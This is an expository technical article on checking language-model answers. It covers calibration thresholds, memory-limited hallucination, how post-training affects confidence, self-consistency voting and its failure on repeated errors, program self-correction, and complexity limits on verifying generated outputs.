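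### When there is only one correct answer

The guarantee against random errors needs no calibration term when every question has exactly one valid answer and at least C possible ones. Some threshold then keeps err_iiv at or below err·C/(2(C − 1)). Kalai and colleagues proved this by averaging over random thresholds. For example, on a question with four choices, a model might give the right answer a probability of 0.6 and the wrong ones 0.3, 0.1 and 0.

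| Threshold | Wrong answers accepted | Right answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.1 | 2 of 3 | Accepted |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 1 of 3 | Accepted |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 0 of 3 | Accepted |
| 0.6 and above | 0 of 3 | Rejected |

A random threshold rejects the right answer 40% of the time, which equals the model's error rate. It accepts each of two wrong answers 10% of the time and the third 20% of the time, so the average false positive rate is 0.4/3, or about 0.133.

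In general, one average is err, the other is at most err/(C − 1), and half their sum gives the bound. The argument requires any probability missing from the one valid reply to be on errors. That isn't true if "I don't know" is also valid, as the model that always abstains shows.

With C = 365, the first two birthday generators both meet this bound exactly. The bound therefore can't be improved without further assumptions, and it doesn't show whether a classifier will catch its generator's own errors. Choosing the threshold with the wrong kind of labelled examples can also do harm. When the errors in the Is-It-Valid test are random, the third generator's classifier misclassifies about 0.01% of the test at a threshold of 1/364 and 5% at a threshold of one half. Anyone who tuned the threshold on that test would pick the lower one, which accepts all of the generator's own errors. It's safer to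 tune the threshold on labelled samples of the generator's actual outputs, and to decide how strict to be based on how much harm an accepted error would do.

### Errors that come from limited memory

Some errors would remain even with ideal training. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study membership testing. A system memorizes a set of facts that have no pattern, like phone numbers, and later has to recognize them among many more plausible claims. Every claim outside the set counts as false. This removes the difficulty that Kalai and colleagues concentrate on, because the system doesn't need to know any fact it hasn't seen. The remaining difficulty is that it has limited memory per fact.

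Birthdays illustrate the trade-off. With five bits of memory per person, a system could divide the calendar into 32 groups of 11 or 12 dates and store which group each person's birthday is in. It would then accept every true date, plus 10 or 11 wrong dates per person. Or it could store nothing about half the people and use ten bits for each of the others, which is enough to store their exact birthdays. It would then accept no wrong dates but reject half of the true ones.

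Guo and Li work out the best possible trade-off when facts are a vanishingly small share of all plausible claims. If the false positive rate is α and the false negative rate is β, with α + β below 1, the memory needed per fact is at least

> (1 − β)·log₂((1 − β)/α) + β·log₂(β/(1 − α)) bits

With five bits per fact, this formula gives the following limits:

| Facts rejected | False claims accepted, at least |
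| --- | --- |
| 0% | 3.1% |
| 10% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 0.024% |

As α approaches zero, the required memory grows without bound unless the system rejects every fact. A system with limited memory therefore can't reduce both accepted errors and rejected facts to zero. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. This limit doesn't apply to birthdays, because there are only 365 possible dates and about 8.5 bits are enough to store one exactly. It does apply to any procedure that accepts or rejects a claim using only what the system has stored, including a long chain of verification steps. Looking the claim up in a database avoids the limit because the database is extra memory.

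A second theorem implies that a good threshold may not exist. If the system gives each claim a score between 0 and 1, and training minimizes the usual logarithmic loss, the best use of limited memory is to give every fact the same high score, give that same score to a fraction of the false claims, and give the rest a score of zero. With five bits per fact, the fraction is 1/32. If training weights facts and false claims equally, the best high score is about 0.97. That score is calibrated on a balanced test, because about 97% of the items that receive it are facts. But no threshold can remove the other 3% without also removing all the facts. So calibration lets someone predict how many of the accepted claims will be false, but it doesn't guarantee that a stricter threshold will remove them.

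To test this, Guo and Li trained small transformers (the type of network used in most language models) to recognize 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. As predicted, some strings outside the set scored as high as strings in it. The model with one parameter per fact used about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the error rates it reached. They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model, on 10,000 invented 13-digit ID numbers or real ISBNs (book identification numbers). Those runs came within 14–22% of the minimum. Pretraining made the model learn faster but didn't noticeably improve the trade-off. When training put more weight on recognizing facts, the model also accepted more false claims.

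This result comes from small models and deliberately patternless facts. A claim that the model can infer from other things it knows, or check by calculation, doesn't take up memory in the same way. For facts like birthdays and phone numbers, though, the result suggests that some confident errors happen because the model's memory is nearly full.

### What post-training does to calibration

The first birthday generator resembles a model after post-training and the second resembles a model before it, though both are extreme cases. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant through stages such as imitating good answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people approve of or that pass an automatic check.

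Poor calibration after post-training isn't always a bad sign. Kalai and colleagues argue that a well-aligned model should be poorly calibrated in their sense, because it should say "I don't know" where a base model would guess. This increases δ but reduces errors. Poor calibration is harmful when the model keeps giving wrong answers and becomes more confident in them.

Rewarding only correct answers encourages that change. A model might have narrowed a birthday down to 14 March, with a 60% chance of being right, and 3 July, with a 40% chance. It will be right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²) if it outputs the dates in those proportions, but 60% of the time if it always outputs 14 March. The reward is therefore highest when the model puts all its probability on 14 March, but its probabilities then no longer reflect the 40% chance that this date is wrong. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes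 that this kind of training can leave most of a model's probability on single outputs. In an experiment with Qwen3-8B in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), training on correctness alone raised the model's average confidence on competition mathematics from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Accuracy also improved, but the model became more confident when it was wrong.

The most detailed evidence on factual questions comes from Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, who compared five base models with their post-trained versions on about 22,000 trivia questions. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which, like Villani's average, doesn't fall automatically with length. Their counts show what would happen if someone accepted only answers with a confidence of at least 0.95:

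| Model | Base: accepted | Base: share wrong | Post-trained: accepted | Post-trained: share wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 2,475 | 3.9% | 5,499 | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,935 | 2.6% | 6,908 | 25.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1,444 | 2.6% | 5,592 | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1,746 | 3.2% | 5,326 | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2,831 | 3.7% | 8,788 | 23.5% |

At a threshold of 0.95, fewer than 5% of the accepted answers are wrong for every base model, as one would hope, compared with 10% to 26% for the post-trained models. The post-trained models accept 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers as their base models. The expected calibration error, which is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across ten ranges of confidence, is 0.02 to 0.10 for the base models and 0.26 to 0.40 for the post-trained models.

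The comparison is a little unfair to the post-trained models, because 0.95 is a much stricter threshold for the base models. At that threshold, the base version of Qwen3-8B rejects 82% of its own correct answers, compared with 39% for the post-trained version. Being equally strict with the post-trained models might not fix them, though. When Huang and colleagues applied an entropy threshold to LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, set to keep 97% of the correct answers, it removed only 4.8% of the confident errors. None of the five methods they tried without retraining removed more than 8.3%.

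They attribute most of the damage to changes in the models' weights rather than to the chat format that post-trained models normally use, but their numbers don't clearly support this. With the chat format, the post-trained Mistral-7B made 1,630 confident errors, compared with 63 for the base model. Removing the format reduced the number to 864, which undid about half of the increase. For Qwen3-8B it undid about two thirds, and for LLaMA-3-8B about 85%. Even without the format, confident errors were at least four times as common as in the base models, so the weights clearly matter, but the format seems to matter about as much or more.

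The format may have this effect partly because it marks an answer as the model's own. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes research in which instruction-tuned models were significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer from a user. That is a bad property in a verifier meant mainly to catch its own errors. The training signal may also contribute. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites work showing that reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, often give higher scores to confident answers whether or not they are right.

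Post-training does not have to make models overconfident. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several reward schemes and found the most overconfidence when the reward depended only on correctness. Models were well calibrated when the reward included a penalty based on the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability of being right and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) used a model's own token-level confidence as the reward, which improved calibration on mathematics and multiple-choice questions without reducing accuracy.

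But better average calibration doesn't necessarily make a useful filter. According to *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, models that report their confidence tend to use only a few values, and they give the same values to correct and incorrect answers, even after calibration training. A threshold can't separate answers that share a value, which is also why it can't separate facts from false claims in Guo and Li's theorem.

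If the base model is also available, it can be used to correct a post-trained model's confidence without retraining. *BaseCal* (2026) does this without labelled answers, using signals from the base model and the post-trained model's internal activations. Earlier work that it describes rescales the post-trained model's probabilities to match those of the base model. Rescaling all the scores by the same rule brings them closer to the model's actual accuracy on average, but it leaves their order unchanged, so a wrong answer that ranked above a right one will still rank above it.

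## Checking an answer by solving the problem again

Someone with only chat access to a model can check its answers by asking the same question several times and comparing the replies. The three birthdays that Kalai and colleagues got from DeepSeek-V3 were all different, so at least two were wrong. When a question has one correct answer, a verifier can solve it k more times and accept a candidate answer if enough of the new answers match it. The share that must match is called the agreement threshold.

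Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question with probability 0.7 and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.3. With k = 5, the chance that exactly four new answers are right is 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3, or 36%, and the chance that all five are right is 0.7⁵, or 17%. A verifier that requires at least four matches therefore accepts the right answer 53% of the time. Swapping 0.7 and 0.3 in the calculation shows that it accepts the wrong answer 3% of the time.

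| Matches required | Right answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 of 5 | 84% | 16% | 7.7% |
| 4 of 5 | 53% | 3% | 2.4% |
| 5 of 5 | 17% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

The last column assumes that the candidates come from the same model, so 30% of them are wrong before any check.

A stricter threshold accepts fewer answers, whether right or wrong, but taking more samples can make the check accept right answers more often and wrong ones less often. Requiring 13 matches out of 25 accepts the right answer 98% of the time and the wrong one 2% of the time. As the number of samples k grows, the share of matches settles near 70% for the right answer and 30% for the wrong one, so any threshold between those two shares separates them almost perfectly.

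This only works if the correct answer is the model's most frequent answer to that question. If the two probabilities were swapped, requiring 13 matches out of 25 would accept the wrong answer 98% of the time. But the correct answer doesn't need a majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a model can be right only 30% of the time and still benefit if its wrong answers are scattered. If each wrong answer has a probability of 1%, requiring two matches out of five accepts the right answer 47% of the time and any particular wrong answer 0.1% of the time.

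Another way to use repeated answers is to choose the most common one. This method, called self-consistency, raised the score of PaLM-540B, an early Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of grade-school maths problems, with 40 samples per problem. According to the guide, accuracy keeps improving with more samples, but that isn't true of every question. DeepSeek-V3 counted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" ten times and answered 2 or 3 each time. The right answer is 1, so choosing the most common answer would have given a wrong one.

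### Average accuracy and accuracy on each question

A model with an average accuracy of 70% may have a 0.7 chance of being right on every question. Or it may always be right on 70% of the questions and always give the same wrong answer to each of the others. Here is what happens to 1,000 candidate answers, one per question, if four of five new answers must match:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
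| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 chance on every question | 370 of 700 | 9 of 300 |
| Certain on 700 questions, steady failure on 300 | 700 of 700 | 300 of 300 |

The model with consistent errors gives the same answer each time it solves a given problem, so checking for agreement catches none of its errors, whatever the threshold or the number of samples.

Real models are usually somewhere in between. Suppose that a model has a 0.9 chance of being right on each of 600 questions and a 0.4 chance on each of the other 400, and that whenever it gets a particular question wrong, it gives the same wrong answer. Its average is again 70%. Taking the most common of three answers raises its accuracy to 72%, but taking the most common of 25 lowers it to 66%. With more samples, its accuracy approaches 60%, because the most common answer is eventually wrong for nearly all of the 400 harder questions.

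Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting does harm on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. A vote over 64 answers was less likely to be right than a single answer on 57% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 66% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama, because a few questions gained as much as 70 percentage points. On questions where at least three quarters of the answers agreed, the most common answer was right 53% of the time for Qwen and 29% for Llama, compared with 25% for random guessing. Both models are weak by 2026 standards and the questions are hard, so these numbers are probably close to the worst case.

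To find out whether re-solving will work, one needs to collect several answers to each question in a labelled set and measure the share of questions on which the most common answer is wrong.

### How well agreement detects errors

The evidence on stronger models is mixed. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 answers per question in each run. GPT-4.1's most common answer was right in 48% of all GPQA cases. Keeping only the cases where at least four fifths of its answers agreed, which were 77% of the total, raised accuracy only to 52%. In a smaller test on Anthropic's models, with ten answers to each of 48 questions, the same filter raised accuracy from 63% to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only from 58% to 64% for Claude Opus 4.7.

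Some of this agreement was on an option's position rather than its content. When Ding reordered the options of 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, although the sample is too small to be sure of the size of the drop. Anyone who re-solves multiple-choice questions should probably shuffle the options each time. Ding also found that sampling only until the answers converged used 60% fewer samples with no loss of accuracy.

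Agreement is a better sign that an answer is correct when many different wrong answers are possible. Ding found a stronger correlation between agreement and correctness on AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers from 0 to 999, than on GPQA. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match. For Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode, it was 26% on AIME and 77% on GPQA.

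Qwen3 models can answer with or without reasoning, so Althoubi could compare the two modes without changing the model's weights. In all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five benchmarks, reasoning made wrong answers more likely to match each other. But it also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half of the eight samples were right, from an average of 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, voting removed about a quarter of the remaining errors in both modes.

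Althoubi also measured how well agreement ranks answers, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the AUROC was 0.92 with reasoning and 0.95 without. The corresponding figures for the other four benchmarks were 0.81 and 0.87. Weighting the votes by other signs of confidence, such as token probabilities, did not significantly beat a plain vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, mostly because the weighted vote nearly always chose the same answer.

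A good ranking can still leave many errors among the accepted answers. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions about finance, mostly from professional exams. They asked each question in several altered forms, for example by paraphrasing it, translating it or reordering the options, and scored the agreement among the answers from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 0.8, the filter rejected only 7.5% of correct answers but accepted 60% of wrong ones. Wrong answers made up 8.7% of all answers and 5.8% of the accepted ones. Requiring perfect agreement would still have accepted 58% of the wrong answers, partly because each score compared only about four answers, so there were few possible scores between 0.8 and 1.

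Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeats every time, which they call self-consistent errors. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the answer the model gives with random sampling turned off. Across nine models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors of other kinds than smaller ones did, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. If that trend continues, checking whether answers agree will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

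A detector that measures disagreement among samples had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors and 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors. This gap is almost true by definition, since Tan and colleagues selected the self-consistent errors for showing no disagreement. Other detectors also did worse on self-consistent errors, which is more informative. Classifiers trained on the model's internal activations scored 0.69 to 0.86 on these errors, and adding a different model's activations raised the scores to 0.79 to 0.93. However, training these classifiers requires labelled answers.

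Results differ on how often two models share errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. But Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared 3.5 times as many errors as they would if they failed independently. A second model is therefore worth consulting, but its agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the models' errors were independent.

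### Correcting a program that is usually right

Repeating a question can't fix an error that occurs every time. For some mathematical functions, however, the correct answer can be worked out from the answers to other, randomly chosen questions. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld developed this method, called self-correction, around 1990. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) introduces it.

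Suppose that a program P is meant to compute a linear function f, which here means that f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y. An example is multiplying a number from 0 to 99 by 7 and keeping the last two digits, with all sums and differences wrapping around at 100. If P always gives 85 for 7 × 12, running it on 12 again repeats the error. We can instead pick a random number r, say 35, and compute P(12 + 35) − P(35). If P is correct on both 47 and 35, this is 29 − 45 = −16, which wraps around to 84, the correct answer.

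Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's method repeats this for many values of r and takes the most common result. If P is wrong on less than a quarter of all inputs, this result is correct for any given input x with a probability that approaches 1 as more values of r are used.

To prove this, let ε be the share of inputs on which P is wrong. Since r is uniformly random, P(r) is wrong with probability ε. For a fixed x, each possible value of x + r comes from exactly one r, so x + r is also uniformly random, and P(x + r) is wrong with probability ε too. The two inputs are related, but the probability that P is wrong on at least one of them is still at most 2ε. Whenever P is right on both,

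> P(x + r) − P(r) = f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x) + f(r) − f(r) = f(x)

So each vote is right with a probability of at least 1 − 2ε, which is more than half when ε is below 1/4. If we choose each r independently, the votes are independent. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent random quantities, then shows that a majority of k votes fails to be right with a probability of at most

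> exp(−2k(1/2 − 2ε)²)

This approaches zero as k grows. The proof places no condition on x, so it also covers the inputs on which P always fails.

If P is wrong on an eighth of its inputs, 37 votes are enough for 99% confidence. If it is wrong on a fifth, the bound requires 231 votes. If it is wrong on a quarter, the method can fail completely. Any two different linear functions from bit strings to a single bit disagree on exactly half of all inputs. Suppose a program matches one function on half of the inputs where they disagree, the other function on the other half, and both everywhere else. It is then wrong on a quarter of all inputs whichever function its author intended, and no procedure could work out from the program alone which one that was.

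Average accuracy is enough here because x + r is equally likely to be any input, whatever x is, so P's errors can't be concentrated on the inputs the method uses for a particular x. Zhang and colleagues' paraphrases don't have this property, since a paraphrased question still depends on the same fact or reasoning.

The user also has to know that P is wrong on less than a quarter of inputs. One test picks random x and y and checks whether P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y). Unlike a program checker, which assesses P's answer to one input, this test assesses P as a whole. It takes three calls to P. Moshkovitz (2016), in *Linearity Testing*, explains that two would not be enough, because some functions that are far from linear match a linear function at any two points. A program that always outputs zero passes the three-call test, so Warmbrand describes a second test, which in our example checks whether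 P(z + 1) = P(z) + 7 for random z.

Similar methods work for multiplying integers, matrices and polynomials. To multiply two numbers, the corrector splits each into two random parts and adds four products, so each vote is right at least three quarters of the time if P is wrong on at most one sixteenth of inputs. For a polynomial of degree d, each vote takes d + 1 calls, and *Self-Correcting Polynomial Programs* (1996) gives a maximum error rate of 1/(4(d + 1)). At degree 9, that means ten calls per vote and an error rate of at most 2.5%. The method could in principle correct a language model's arithmetic, but it can't correct a person's birthday, because the birthdays of randomly chosen strangers don't determine it.

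### When many answers are valid

Voting relies on correct answers matching each other, but two correct proofs, programs or essays rarely match word for word. Suppose a model always writes one of 1,000 correct programs, each equally likely. A verifier that samples five new programs and requires at least one to be identical to the candidate would reject about 99.5% of candidates, even though all of them are correct.

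In mathematics, one can often compare solutions by their final results alone. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) does this because correct solutions reach the same result through different working. However, *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* (2025) notes that ordinary voting needs answers that are easy to extract and standardize.

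For other text, a verifier can group answers by meaning, as Nakkiran and colleagues did to measure calibration. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a language model. In the simplest version, which needs no token probabilities, they calculate

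> semantic entropy = −Σ q·log q

where q is the share of answers in each group. Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0, an even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and ten different meanings give 2.3. A limit on the entropy works much like an agreement threshold.

Across 30 combinations of models from 2023 and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without grouping. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, and they acknowledge that it doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong.

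The method can also group answers incorrectly. In one example, the model gave a date as "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in two others. The method put these in separate groups and predicted an error, although all three answers were acceptable. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (2026) instead uses a pretrained embedding model to convert each answer into a vector, then groups vectors that are close together. This avoids comparing answers pair by pair for implication, but it could plausibly merge answers that differ in one crucial word or number.

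Whole paragraphs are harder to group, because two accurate biographies of the same person may mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and asked GPT-4 those questions again, so they could compare answers about one fact at a time.

Programs can be compared by running them. In *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) ran 64 candidate programs for each task on the same test inputs and chose the one whose outputs most often matched those of the others. They counted partial matches, because requiring identical outputs on every input can separate two programs that differ only on one unusual case. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, this method solved 41% of the tasks in LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, compared with 31% for a single attempt. At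 least one of the 64 programs was correct on 49% of the tasks, so voting chose a correct program for most of the tasks that had one.

Launer and colleagues then trained the model to match the outputs that won the vote. Its success rate on a single attempt rose to about 37%, but the share of tasks it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell to about 45%. They attribute the drop to the model's attempts often agreeing on incorrect programs, which training then rewarded.

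Proofs are harder to compare than programs. Every attempted proof of a theorem ends with the same statement, so comparing conclusions can't distinguish valid proofs from invalid ones. Comparing steps would put valid proofs into different groups if they use different methods. Essays have a similar problem, since two good ones may argue for opposite conclusions. A verifier can still work out again the parts that have a single answer, such as a calculation in a proof or a date in an essay.

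## Tasks where generating is easy and checking is hard, and the reverse

When a problem has many valid outputs that rarely match each other, solving it again and comparing the results is little help in checking an output. For some of these problems, an output can be checked quickly without the generator, as a completed Sudoku grid can. For others, there is a generator that never makes a mistake but no efficient verifier, if a standard assumption of cryptography is true.

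### Easy to check, hard to find

Suppose you want to choose some of the weights 14, 23, 31, 47, 58 and 66 so that they add up to exactly 136. Checking the answer 31 + 47 + 58 takes two additions, but finding it may mean trying many of the 64 possible selections, and each extra weight doubles the number of selections. This is a form of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, which means that an efficient algorithm for it would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this problem to show that getting a valid output from a language model can be NP-hard even if every output is easy to check and the model gives every output a nonzero probability. The model can be as simple as one that includes each weight independently with probability 1/2.

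Choosing a solution first and building the problem from it avoids having to search for the solution. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, give the example of sentences that begin "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A program can produce correct sentences like this by picking two primes, such as 101 and 103, multiplying them, and writing that the prime factors of 10403 are 101 and 103. But a model that writes from left to right has to write the number before its factors. Its next-token probabilities depend only on the text so far, so it can't pick the primes in advance and store them. If factoring large numbers is hard, as cryptographers usually assume, the model will fail once the numbers are long enough. It would not have this problem if the sentence listed the factors first.

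Cao and Vempala's main theorem is consistent with this because it doesn't provide an efficient way to factor numbers or solve knapsack problems. It covers training data in which a small recurrent network can check any stretch of k tokens. Minimizing the ordinary next-token loss then produces a model whose k-token outputs fail the check, on average, at most slightly more often than the training data do, even if nobody building the model knows what the check is. The model's size grows only polynomially with k, but the bound on its running time grows exponentially.

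### What a next-token model cannot represent

An easy check doesn't even guarantee that a next-token model can represent the set of valid outputs. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, showed this with logical formulas such as

> (A or not B or C) and (A or not D)

Each letter stands for true or false. Making A, B and D true and C false satisfies the formula, which anyone can confirm by substitution. Deciding whether a formula has any satisfying assignment is much harder. This problem, called satisfiability or SAT, is NP-complete, meaning it is both in NP and NP-hard.

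A next-token model would solve SAT efficiently if it could output every text consisting of a formula followed by an assignment that satisfies it, and nothing else. To find out whether a formula is satisfiable, one could feed it to the model and multiply the probabilities of the formula's tokens. The product is positive if the formula is satisfiable, because at least one valid text then begins with it, and zero otherwise.

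For a single model of fixed size, this is impossible if P ≠ NP. Lin and colleagues also allow larger models for longer texts, as long as the number of parameters grows polynomially, and they place no limit on the data or computation used to find the parameters. Ruling out those models requires the stronger assumption that NP is not contained in P/poly, the class of problems that an efficient algorithm can solve given a polynomial amount of precomputed advice for each input length. If that assumption were false, the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes built on NP, would collapse to its second level, which most researchers think is unlikely.

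Filtering a model's outputs leads to the same difficulty. Suppose a model writes a random formula and a random assignment, and a program discards every text in which the assignment doesn't satisfy the formula. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) proves that if P ≠ NP, there are cases like this in which no efficient next-token model has exactly the same distribution as the filtered outputs. Running the original model until an output passes still samples from that distribution, but it takes about a million attempts if one output in a million passes.

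These results concern the probabilities assigned by a model that writes only valid texts. The same network may still be able to check an assignment when asked, since it then only has to substitute the values and answer yes or no. So the likelihood threshold fails here, but asking the network for a verdict could work.

### A perfect generator with no efficient verifier

The opposite case uses a pseudorandom generator, a function G that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a longer string that looks random. Suppose G turns n bits into 2n bits and runs in polynomial time. It is pseudorandom if no polynomial-time algorithm can tell its outputs from truly random 2n-bit strings with more than a negligible advantage. The advantage is the difference between the algorithm's chance of accepting an output of G and its chance of accepting a random string. It is negligible if, as n grows,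 it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², and every other fixed power of 1/n.

Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis (2026), in *PAC Learning to Sample*, use this toy version with n = 2:

| Seed | Output |
| --- | --- |
| 00 | 1000 |
| 01 | 0110 |
| 10 | 0111 |
| 11 | 1101 |

Let V be the set of strings that G can produce from an n-bit seed, and E the set of all other strings of the same length. In the toy version, where n = 2, V contains four strings and E contains twelve. Anyone can generate a valid string by applying G to a random seed. Anyone can also check a string in the toy version by trying all four seeds, but with n = 256 there are about 10⁷⁷ seeds, which is too many to try.

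No better method of checking exists if G is pseudorandom. An efficient test that accepted every string in V and rejected every string in E would always accept an output of G. V contains at most 2ⁿ of the 2²ⁿ strings, so the test would accept a truly random string with probability at most 1/2ⁿ. It would then distinguish G's outputs from random strings almost perfectly, which contradicts the definition of pseudorandomness.

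The argument also rules out verifiers that are only fairly good. On the Is-It-Valid test, the share of valid strings a verifier accepts minus the share of errors it accepts equals 1 − 2·err_iiv. Nearly all strings of 2n bits are errors, so a random error is almost the same as a random string, and this difference must be negligible for any efficient verifier. Its error rate, err_iiv, is therefore close to one half, which is hardly better than guessing at random.

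All this depends on pseudorandom generators existing, which nobody has proved. Håstad, Impagliazzo and colleagues (1999) showed in *A Pseudorandom Generator from Any One-Way Function* that these generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. Assuming that one-way functions exist is stronger than assuming P ≠ NP. Membership in V is an NP problem because a seed proves that a string is valid, so if P equalled NP, there would be an efficient test. But even if P ≠ NP, NP problems could be hard in the worst case and easy for nearly every input that comes up, and then there might be no one-way functions.

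The Is-It-Valid theorem still holds here. If the training data come from the same source as the generator's outputs, the calibration gap δ and the generative error rate are both zero. In the toy version, every valid string has a probability of 1/4 and every error has a probability of zero, so a classifier with a likelihood threshold of 1/12 makes no mistakes. The theorem's inequality becomes 0 ≥ 2·0 − 4/12 − 0, which is true. For larger n, the classifier is still perfect and the term |V|/|E| is almost zero.

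The classifier is hard to run. The probability of a string x is the number of seeds that produce x, divided by 2ⁿ. Any efficient way to tell whether this number is zero would break G, because it would be a membership test. Kalai and colleagues correctly note that their lower bounds on errors don't need the probabilities to be efficiently computable, but anyone who wants to use the classifier has to compute them efficiently.

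Other ways of deriving a verifier from the generator also fail. Sampling more strings to look for a match doesn't work, because each new string matches a given candidate with a probability of about 1/2ⁿ. Training a network on labelled examples also fails if both the training and the network are efficient, since the result would be an efficient verifier. The person who generated a string can prove that it is valid by supplying the seed as a certificate, but a verifier that receives only the string can't recover the seed.

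### Answers that follow hidden reasoning

An ordinary next-token model can't be the generator in this example. Its probabilities are easy to compute, so if it produced only outputs of G, with roughly the right frequencies, they would give away which strings are valid. A model that reasons before it answers doesn't have this limitation. It could write a random seed in its reasoning, work out G step by step, and show the user only the result. Every token would still be easy to sample. The probability of the visible answer, however, is the sum over chains of reasoning mentioned earlier,

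> p̂(answer) = Σ p̂(r) · p̂(answer | r)

where r is a chain of reasoning. Each term is easy to compute, but there are too many of them to add up.

Lin and colleagues compare this arrangement with other types of model, including energy-based models, which give outputs scores that don't have to add up to 1.

| Type of model | Moderate size | Efficient scoring | Efficient sampling | Possible sets of outputs |
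| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next-token model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some sets that are easy to check, but not all |
| Energy-based model | Yes | Yes | No | All sets that are easy to check, but no NP-complete ones |
| Next-token model with hidden text | Yes | No | Yes | All sets in NP |
| Lookup table | No | Yes | Yes | Any set |

SAT provides an example of the third row. A model writes a random formula and a random assignment in its reasoning. If the assignment satisfies the formula, the model outputs the formula without the assignment. Otherwise it outputs the one-letter formula "A". Everything it outputs is satisfiable, and every satisfiable formula up to its length limit has some chance of appearing. Yet deciding whether a given formula could be one of its outputs is NP-complete. This example assumes only that P ≠ NP, but it is weaker than the pseudorandom generator in another way,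 because it shows only that some formulas are hard to check, and typical ones may be easy.

The exact probability of an answer can be hard to compute even when there are only two possible answers. In a variant of the earlier example, the user supplies a formula, and the model writes a random assignment in its reasoning, then answers "yes" if the assignment satisfies the formula and "no" if it doesn't. Of the 16 possible assignments to the four letters in the formula above, 11 satisfy it, so the model answers "yes" with probability 11/16. In general, the probability of "yes" is the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula, so computing it exactly is as hard as counting the satisfying assignments, which is #P-hard.

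The same thing happens with much simpler questions. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) considers the probability that a text of a given length ends in the word "love". Calculating this directly means adding up the probabilities of every text with that ending, and there are nearly 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ of them for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a text of 1,000 tokens. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) confirms that there is no general shortcut, because exact calculations of this type are #P-hard even when the condition is on the end of a fixed-length text.

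Models in which each word depends only on the one before it allow a shortcut. You can keep a list of how likely each word is at the current position and update it one position at a time, which merges all the texts that currently end in the same word. In modern language models, each word depends on the whole preceding text, so two texts with the same last word can't be merged this way.

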